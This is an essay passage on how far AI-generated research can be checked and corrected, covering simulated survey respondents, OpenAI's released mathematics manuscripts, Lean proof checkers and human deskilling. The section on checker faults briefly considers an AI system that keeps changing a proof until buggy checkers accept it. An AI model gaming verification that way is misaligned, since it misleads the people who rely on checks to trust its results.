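Simulated results differ from human ones partly because of how models choose an answer. If 60 per cent of people with a certain profile would say yes, a model that always gives the likelier answer will say yes for all of them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the percentages cut the gap by more than half. Even then, about 22 per cent of the answers would have had to change to match the human results.

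Results for subgroups are often worse than the overall figures suggest. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated approval of President Trump was off by only about four points overall, but opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents was off by roughly 15 points on average, and some small subgroups by as much as 30. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But academic researchers found similar weaknesses when they compared 18 models with a large American election study, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) report in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*

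A large error in a small group of respondents barely changes a survey's overall figure. Checking questions one at a time can also miss implausible combinations of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests whether simulated samples contain the same kinds of respondent as human ones. Under its main settings, every language model tested did worse than a crude program that drew each of a person's answers independently of the others.

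### A new question in Baltimore

The strongest test on new questions comes from the Baltimore Area Survey. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built a simulated twin of each of the 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, using 258 of that person's answers. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The team registered its predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. In the new survey, 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

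The simulation ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). It was better at predicting which questions would divide city from county residents, at 0.88. It did not reliably predict which questions would produce the most varied answers (0.31) or divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). For differences between full-time workers and unemployed people, the correlation was 0.57. That result passed the registered threshold only after the team corrected a coding error that had discarded valid simulated answers.

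When the ten questions that had appeared in the 2024 survey were excluded, the correlation for average answers rose to 0.80, so a question's being new was not enough to make the model fail. The model did worse on local knowledge. In the simulation, 4 per cent of residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, while the real figure was 56 per cent.

One completely new question asked how satisfied people were with businesses in or near their neighbourhood. The five answers ranged from "not at all" (0) to "extremely satisfied" (1).

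| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Full-time workers' lead over unemployed people, in standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The simulation got the average right, but its variance was less than half the real one, and its gap between workers and unemployed people was far too large. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was about 0.17 in the simulation and 0.26 in the survey. The simulated gap was 0.95 standard deviations, or 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.16, about two-thirds of a step on the five-point scale. The real gap was 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.06 × 0.26 ≈ 0.016, less than a tenth of a step. A city official who had only the simulation might have concluded that local businesses were failing the unemployed.

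Only 51 unemployed people took the 2026 survey, so the real gap is uncertain. Ignoring the survey's weights, its standard error is about

√(1/51 + 1/563) ≈ 0.15,

where 563 is the number of full-time workers. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.35, but not 0.95.

Nobody could have found this error by studying the simulation. A larger simulated sample would only have estimated the wrong gap more precisely, and no earlier survey had asked the question. Distrusting every large gap between workers and unemployed people would have meant rejecting the prediction for car use, which was close, with a simulated gap of 1.12 and a real one of 1.24. Only new answers from residents could show which of the two predictions was wrong.

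### Choosing a study and reporting a finding

Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which questions to test on people, not to replace the survey. This use meets the criterion's first two conditions, because people's answers can contradict the model's prediction and do not come from the model.

How much a pilot simulation helps depends on how researchers use its results. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for changing people's behaviour, 10 of which work. A model with the two highest rates in Cui's study would give significant results for about 8 of the 10 and for about 75 of the other 90. Only about one in ten of the ideas with significant results would work, no better than choosing at random. Ranking the ideas by predicted effect is more promising, given the correlation of 0.85.

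When laboratories use simulations to screen ideas for studies, testing on people exposes the bad ideas that pass. But nobody tests the good ideas that are screened out, which may include the most interesting ones. Pardo-Guerra (2026) argues in *Machine Demons* that language models are unlikely to get beyond the patterns in their training data, which limits their ability to surprise. A laboratory could guard against losing good ideas by running a few of the rejected studies, chosen at random. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations alongside the final human results, so others can measure how well the screening works.

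Publishing a simulation as the finding is a different case. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* describes an Axios story on maternal health that presented results from the company Aaru as the views of American adults. Axios later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. The note corrected the description of the method, but readers could not tell from it whether the results were right.

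Another team could rerun a simulated survey and get the same numbers, but this would show only that the model is consistent. The numbers also depend on choices such as the model and the wording of the persona, so a researcher could try many versions and publish the most striking result. As a safeguard, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) proposes that, where human data exist, researchers choose the settings using half of the human participants and then test them on the other half.

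Opinion also changes, so the chance to correct a simulated poll soon passes. A laboratory can store a powder and X-ray it again years later, but nobody can go back and ask people what they thought last October. Election forecasts are an exception, because officials count the votes. In 14 Senate races in 2026, the typical error in the winning margin was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

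Some critics reject substitution on principle. Pew Research Center does not report simulated opinion, partly because it considers asking real people the point of polling. In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West likewise argue that studying people's opinions requires "actual people". The criterion supports a narrower objection. A simulated poll may be right, but readers cannot discover any errors in it unless someone asks people.

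### Calibration with real answers

Defenders of simulation can reply that researchers can survey some real people and use their answers to correct the model's. Suppose a council asks 400 residents about a new tram line, and 48 per cent support it. A model given the same residents' profiles predicts 60 per cent. It predicts 58 per cent for 10,000 other profiles from the same population. The model's prediction was 12 points too high for the residents the council surveyed, so the council subtracts 12 from 58 and gets an estimate of 46 per cent.

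Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Hullman and colleagues review, generalises this:

estimate = *H* − λ(*M*₁ − *M*₂)

Here *H* is the human average, *M*₁ is the model's average for the same people, and *M*₂ is its average for the other profiles. The tram example uses λ = 1. In practice, statisticians choose the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will be almost the same as the human average.

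The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. For a simple average, even an unlimited supply of simulated answers makes *n* human answers worth only

*n* / (1 − *r*²).

With *r* = 0.35, 1,000 human answers are worth about 1,140. With *r* = 0.7 they are worth about 1,960.

So far, adding simulated answers to human ones has brought only small gains. Hullman and colleagues cite work by David Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study, adding simulated answers to 100 human ones made the data worth up to 14 per cent more.

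Calibration does not start to work at a fixed number of human answers, but with gains of this size it needs nearly as many as an ordinary survey. Estimating a percentage to within 3 points either way normally takes about 1,070 randomly chosen people, and a 14 per cent gain reduces that to about 940. Equally precise estimates for unemployed residents would require about 940 of them, and the Baltimore survey had 51.

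With a large enough human sample from the right population, calibration keeps the model's errors from biasing the estimate. A single estimate can still be far from the truth, because the model's error may be measured poorly by chance in a small sample. Calibration also applies only to the question people answered and the population they came from. Skipping it because a model is accurate is risky. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate still made an estimate wrong by roughly 30 per cent, because the errors were related to what the researchers were studying.

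The answers in the calibration sample must also come from real people. Pew Research Center says that bad actors now use AI to fake survey responses at scale, which threatens online polls that anyone can join. If fake responses entered the sample, the model's predictions might agree with them, making its errors look smaller than they are. In a report on bogus respondents, Pew Research Center (2026) says that polls which recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune.

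### Questions that researchers cannot ask

Researchers cannot calibrate a simulation when they cannot ask anyone the question. The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans suggest that simulation could help in such cases, including when researchers want to study past attitudes or experiments too harmful to run. One of their examples is a riskier version of the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners until the organisers stopped it after six days.

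The argument for simulation is strongest for experiments that researchers cannot run on people, because the alternative may be no evidence at all. But simulations may also be least accurate for these experiments. In Cui's study, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, and researchers had been able to run those experiments on people.

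Part of such a claim may still be open to correction. Researchers can compare a simulation of 1950s opinion with surveys from that decade, or run a milder version of a dangerous experiment with volunteers. A good match would make the simulation more credible, but it would not show what happens at the dangerous level. A paper that reports such a result should present it as a hypothesis and name the observation that could contradict it, in case someone later finds a safe way to make that observation.

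## OpenAI's mathematics papers, which observation cannot test

The criterion defines correction in terms of observation, so it is unclear whether it applies to mathematics. A reader can find a mistake in a proof by working through it, and measuring the world would not help. Finding the errors in a simulated survey, by contrast, requires asking people.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checkable proofs might contain errors.

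Some of the manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October, with notes explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. The 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because they were not a random sample.

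About 45 per cent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians rely on far more theorems than they could check themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is meant to relieve it. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

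One of de Moura's examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In the code, a number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that *n*² is odd, the author has to supply a whole number *m* such that *n*² = 2*m* + 1. The number 2*k*² + 2*k* works, because

(2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.

The kernel confirms that this follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If the author had made a sign error and supplied 2*k*² − 2*k*, the kernel would have rejected the proof. With *k* = 1, for instance, the left side would be 9 and the right side 1.

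Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. AI has also made Lean easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now use AI models to verify their own papers in Lean.

### Matching the code to the theorem

The kernel cannot check whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A programmer could easily write "natural numbers" for *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code would be false.

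People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the code said that the equation has no solutions for *some* exponent of 3 or more, rather than for every such exponent. A proof for *n* = 3 would then be enough, and mathematicians have known one for centuries. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and a careless reader might think it proved Fermat's theorem.

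Xena counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that its main theorem was checked.

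Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is scattered over thousands of pages. To understand the statement, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof is weaker evidence against a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier.

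Still, 5,600 lines is far less than a person would have to read to check the proof itself. A proof checker therefore helps meet the criterion's fourth condition, that enough skilled people have time to check, because they only have to read the statement and its definitions.

Someone must also run the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It would be better if outsiders could check the work without using the producer's equipment.

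In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code, but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage. One reason to take this warning seriously is that errors in shared definitions can spread to everything people build on them.

People have to check the proofs in the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, or have them formalised. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) argues that such checking will become harder and more expensive as AI uses up the easier problems. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. AlphaFold's confidence scores show biologists which parts of a predicted structure are doubtful, but a mathematician reading a long AI-written proof may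 have no such guide.

### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this with each result. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

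The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so people could have used the same bug to "prove" anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

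The false proof had also passed a week-old version of Nanoda, Chris Bailey's independently written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura is more optimistic because it took two unrelated bugs for the false proof to get through, and Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Users therefore need up-to-date versions of both programs.

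Two checkers protect better against honest mistakes than against a determined search for weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker independently accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. An honest mistake would then get past both about once in a million. But an AI system that keeps changing its proof until both checkers accept it might make a million attempts. In the Collatz proof, Lean's kernel failed to inspect an expression, and the old version of Nanoda accepted it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug.

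Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including Nanoda, and users can run them all with one command. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche will not accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent, and the official kernel checked this proof. If Claude had also written the theorem under test, con-leche alone would not be the independent check that the criterion's second condition requires. Running the other checkers largely solves this problem.

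People must also trust any code the proof imports. According to Lean's manual, a check is meaningful only if the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest and nobody has added an unsound axiom, an assumption from which false statements follow.

### The four-colour theorem

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof they could not check by hand. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that people could read, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

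In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof relied on a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country with a neighbour would give a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. The country could then be restored and given the fourth colour, because its three neighbours would use at most three.

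Appel and Haken ruled out well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries in a similar way, and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them, so no such map can exist. Ruling out the arrangements took the computer more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat all of its work by hand.

Many mathematicians were uneasy about this. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had brought experiment into mathematics, because anyone who accepted it had to trust what a physical machine had done. Acceptance grew as other people checked the work. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they published a corrected version in 1989. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, still using a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal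 proof in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. The theorem is now a standard example of a formalised result, and Hales (2026) puts it first on his list in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

An error in a human-readable proof had gone unnoticed for 11 years. The computer-assisted proof became more credible each time people repeated or simplified it, so independent checking did more to establish the theorem than being able to read every line.

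### Restricting the criterion or widening it

No one needed an observation, in the ordinary sense, to find the flaw in Kempe's proof or the sign error in OpenAI's papers. The criterion must therefore either exclude mathematics or allow tests other than observation.

Restricting the criterion to claims about the world would keep its meaning clear, and mathematicians already have a strict standard in proof. But several of the five conditions matter just as much for mathematics. The 722 manuscripts also need skilled readers, and any corrections must reach the papers that depend on the manuscripts. Many papers also make both mathematical and empirical claims, so the criterion would apply to only part of each. A medical study may rely on a theorem about its statistical method, and a mistake in that theorem could do as much harm as a faulty measurement.

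The wider version would accept any test, provided the AI that made the claim does not determine its result. Calculating a counterexample would count. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can check this, no matter who claimed the formula always works. Peirce would probably have approved, since he thought mathematicians experiment on diagrams and observe the results.

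This version risks allowing too much. Language models from different companies are nominally independent, so a simulated survey might pass because a second simulation agreed with it. Heavy use of proof checkers could also leave people very little part in correction if one machine wrote the proofs, another checked them and nobody read the statements.

The wider version is better, provided that the test can expose the kinds of error a claim might contain. Testing a claim about the world takes an observation, while testing a theorem takes checking the steps against agreed rules and having a person confirm that the statement is the intended one. Hales's list of formalised theorems includes one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A proof checker can confirm what follows from the equations, but people need measurements to find out how well the equations describe water.

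### What the Fields medallists want from mathematics

Some mathematicians would object to mass-produced proofs even if every one were correct. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao published it on 11 September, a few weeks before OpenAI's release. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding.

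The medallists say a famous problem is useful partly because of the work that follows its solution. Mathematicians give talks, simplify the argument and connect it to older ideas, until a student can learn it from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce results, which leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

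A group of professional mathematicians protested the release itself, calling it a display of power and urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomes review and regards the papers as part of an iterative process.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that a community can work out what an AI-written proof means after it is produced, as it does with difficult human proofs.

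Nguyen's answer is plausible for proofs that contain a new idea, if mathematicians have the time and interest to look for it. The medallists are concerned about what happens if they don't. A proof can meet even the widened criterion and still be what Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, call verified but not understood. The four-colour theorem has been in something like that state for half a century. Mathematicians have simplified its proof since 1976, but they haven't found one that a person can check without a computer.

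## Proposals to require human understanding and direction

The Fields medallists want mathematicians to understand results, not just have correct proofs of them. Two proposals from 2026 would apply a similar requirement to other sciences. The astrophysicist David Hogg asks what astrophysics is for before considering how much of it machines should do. The computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni propose a test for every stage of research in any field. Both proposals would rule out some work that meets all five conditions of the criterion.

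### What astrophysics is for

Hogg starts from points on which he hopes astrophysicists agree. One is that people are always the ends of research and never merely the means. A professor should give a doctoral student a task because the student will gain from it, so Hogg is uncomfortable when colleagues say that a language model does something "better than a graduate student". He also holds that astrophysics is, roughly, its literature. An unpublished measurement does not become part of the science, and authors have a duty to cite whatever bears on their work. Authors cannot check everything they cite, so they have to trust most of it. If much of the literature became untrustworthy, astronomers would have an enormous amount to check.

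Astrophysics also has no "clinical value", in Hogg's phrase. Nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. This makes errors harder to find. If biologists are wrong about a protein, a drug designed around it will fail and expose the mistake, but an error about a distant galaxy can mislead other astronomers for years. Astronomers also can't repeat some observations, such as those of a supernova. They check many results by inspecting the data and code, so correction depends heavily on how many of them have the skill and time to do so.

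Hogg's most contentious claim is that finding out the answers is not why astrophysicists do astrophysics. Anyone who can earn a doctorate in the subject, he argues, could make more money in finance and pay several astronomers to find the answers sooner. Since astrophysicists don't do this, he concludes that they must want to do the work themselves. The argument proves less than Hogg thinks, because a person can want to know the age of the universe and also want to be the one who measures it, and few people can count on making a fortune.

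### Let them cook, or ban and punish

Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. Under the one he calls "let-them-cook", machines would plan, carry out and write up nearly all of astrophysics, and people would read and discuss the results. He grants that this would produce new knowledge efficiently, but objects that people become astrophysicists only by doing astrophysics, so eventually there would be no astrophysicists left.

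Hogg doubts that people and machines could simply work side by side, because machines would be so much faster. A model that finishes in minutes what takes a team months is about 10⁵ times as fast, and he guesses that American astronomers have enough computing power to run about 10⁴ copies, for a combined factor of 10⁹. For every astronomer who now writes two papers a year, the machines could write two billion, or about 63 a second. Hogg suspects that the figure is wrong, since there are not a billion good ideas for projects each year. But even a far smaller factor would leave too few people to check the papers.

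If the machines worked slowly enough for people to keep up, let-them-cook could meet the criterion, at least while trained astronomers remained. Hogg would still object, because people would read the science but no longer practise it. That objection goes beyond correctability and also depends on astronomy's lack of clinical value. Hogg accepts that there might be room for debate in sciences whose results help people.

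Hogg's other extreme, "ban-and-punish", would forbid all but the most menial uses of language models. He thinks it would violate academic freedom, waste public money and start an arms race between the models and the software that detects their use. An experiment with programmers suggests that he is right about enforcement. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

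Hogg does not find a middle way that he can fully defend, but he passes on two rules of thumb from colleagues. Researchers might ask a model only for the kind of help they would ask of a colleague who is not a co-author. They might also avoid giving readers anything that took much less time to write than to read. He insists only on disclosure, which might have to include every exchange with the model. That would help meet the criterion's third condition, a traceable record.

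### Rao's reply

Rao (2026) argues in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* that large numbers of machine-written papers could be good for astrophysics. The argument rests on two assumptions that Rao calls extreme: that astrophysicists are so busy writing papers that they have stopped doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but cannot do astrophysics. If both are true, AI will make the number of papers useless as a measure of a scientist. Astrophysicists will have to stand out through original ideas, while AI handles the routine work.

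Rao admits that the evidence for the assumptions is anecdotal. The assumption about AI looks especially weak after OpenAI's mathematics release, which included a solution to a problem open since 1960. Rao gives no strong reason why AI could do original work in mathematics but not in astrophysics.

The reply also separates writing from research more sharply than many scientists would. In the debate that Binz and colleagues published, Bender, Bergstrom and West call this separation a "false dichotomy", because researchers work out their ideas as they write. Rao says in closing that writing the article clarified many of its ideas, which supports their point.

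Rao predicts that post-doctoral jobs will probably disappear, followed by doctoral places, because professors will no longer need people for routine tasks. Future astrophysicists would learn after being hired. This raises a more serious problem for correction, because many people learn what a bad calibration looks like by doing routine tasks. Rao's alternative to counting papers is more promising. Reviews would be open, and a public record would show how good each reviewer's opinions had been, much like a chess rating. Such a system could reward people for finding errors.

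### A test that assumes better machines

Heidari and Mohseni do not rely on anything that AI cannot do. They assume that it is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so no improvement in the models can refute them. Even then, they argue, people should lead research, because one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding of the world in the service of human ends. Their test for handing a task to AI has two parts:

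- **Human understanding:** the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Being able to contest a claim is close to correctability, but the test also requires that people can explain the claim. Human direction is a further requirement, because a field could correct every error in its papers and still study the wrong questions. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing research questions to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, people would still have to vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. Heidari and Mohseni admit that how scientists and funders now choose questions falls well short of this ideal.

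The test gives different results at different stages of research.

| Stage | What AI may do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Parts that contribute little to understanding, such as screening papers for a review | Parts that produce the understanding, such as an ethnographer's time with a community |
| Validation | Most checks, including proofs, code and quotations, and routine repairs | Understand any error whose correction changes a result |
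| Peer review | Openly check statistics, code and references | Judge the central argument, with a reviewer whom the editor knows by name |

Beginners are an exception at the first two stages, where they should do the work and correct their own mistakes without AI until they are competent. AI may also replicate published studies, but Heidari and Mohseni want humans to keep doing the criticism after publication.

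This last recommendation is hard to accept because human reviewers found so few planted errors without AI help. Under the criterion, a correction would still count if an AI auditor pointed to a wrong number that anyone can look up.

Heidari and Mohseni are more realistic about enforcement. Because nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a result before asking a model, they would test whether the researcher can defend the work unaided, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support from competitive programming. It follows 10,419 users of a practice website and links them to two international contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds let in people who used AI to supplement their practice and kept out those who used it as a substitute. But the study had no direct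 record of AI use, so it inferred it from signs such as how often a first attempt succeeded.

They used AI to write part of their own paper. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without it, but Claude suggested the initial wording of the two-part test and drafted several later passages. Their rules allow this if the authors worked out the argument first and can defend every claim.

### Verified and understood

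AI may produce correct results faster than people can make sense of them, so Heidari and Mohseni propose labeling findings as verified or understood. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. It is understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

Researchers who report an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and researchers who later rely on a result that nobody understands would say so. The second disclosure would also help readers know which conclusions to reconsider when somebody finds an error. Funders would pay for efforts to understand such results, giving priority to those that would cause serious harm or undermine many other results if they proved wrong.

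The test can be applied to baricitinib, an arthritis drug that BenevolentAI's system helped to identify as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The case meets the test's requirement for human direction, because people chose the disease, Richardson's team put their names to the suggestion, and doctors and regulators decided whether patients should have the drug. At first the suggestion was only a hypothesis and deserved neither label. It became a verified finding when the RECOVERY trial found fewer deaths among patients assigned to the drug.

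People partly understand the baricitinib result, so a label of either "understood" or "not understood" does not describe it well. Doctors already knew that the drug blocks enzymes that carry inflammatory signals, and severe COVID-19 often involves too much inflammation. Richardson's team also thought the drug might keep the virus out of cells. Nobody can tell from death rates how much each effect contributed.

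Suppose nobody had any idea why the drug worked. Heidari and Mohseni would still let doctors prescribe it, labelled as verified but not understood, and the criterion would allow the same. The criterion would then require only that people keep watching for signs that the claim is wrong, while Heidari and Mohseni also want scientists to find the explanation.

### Skills that have to be passed on

The criterion refers to people working now, who will retire. Outside chemists caught the A-Lab's errors because they knew papers from the 1980s and could recognise a bad fit between two curves. Heidari and Mohseni draw on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought scientists pass on some skills in person because nobody can write them down completely.

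A field could lose such skills without anyone noticing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and all of them can check its results. Each year 40 retire and 40 newcomers replace them, but only half the newcomers learn to check, because AI did their exercises. After ten years the field has 800 capable checkers. After 25 years, when the original thousand have gone, it has 500, though it still has 1,000 members and its papers may look as good as ever.

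Several experiments have tested whether AI help impairs learning. In their main study, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without the assistant, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill most important for correction. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

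Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, and four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the gaps in scores may partly reflect differences among the programmers.

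The largest set of experiments, with 1,222 participants, used simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that knew the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment the AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent. That comparison was slightly unfair, because the assistant could answer for people who could not do fractions, so the rule for excluding such people worked less well in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this, and the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent.

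In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The session lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a right answer. The result may therefore reflect effort as much as skill, but effort also matters in checking because most checks are dull.

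Assistants designed to give hints and withhold answers have prevented loss of skill in earlier studies, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), but they have not yet left people better off than having no AI. The price of help may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost less, and that those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.

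### Experienced doctors after AI

Experts may also lose skills that beginners fail to acquire. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, sometimes with AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software.

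*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the study: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, likewise concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting any loss is.

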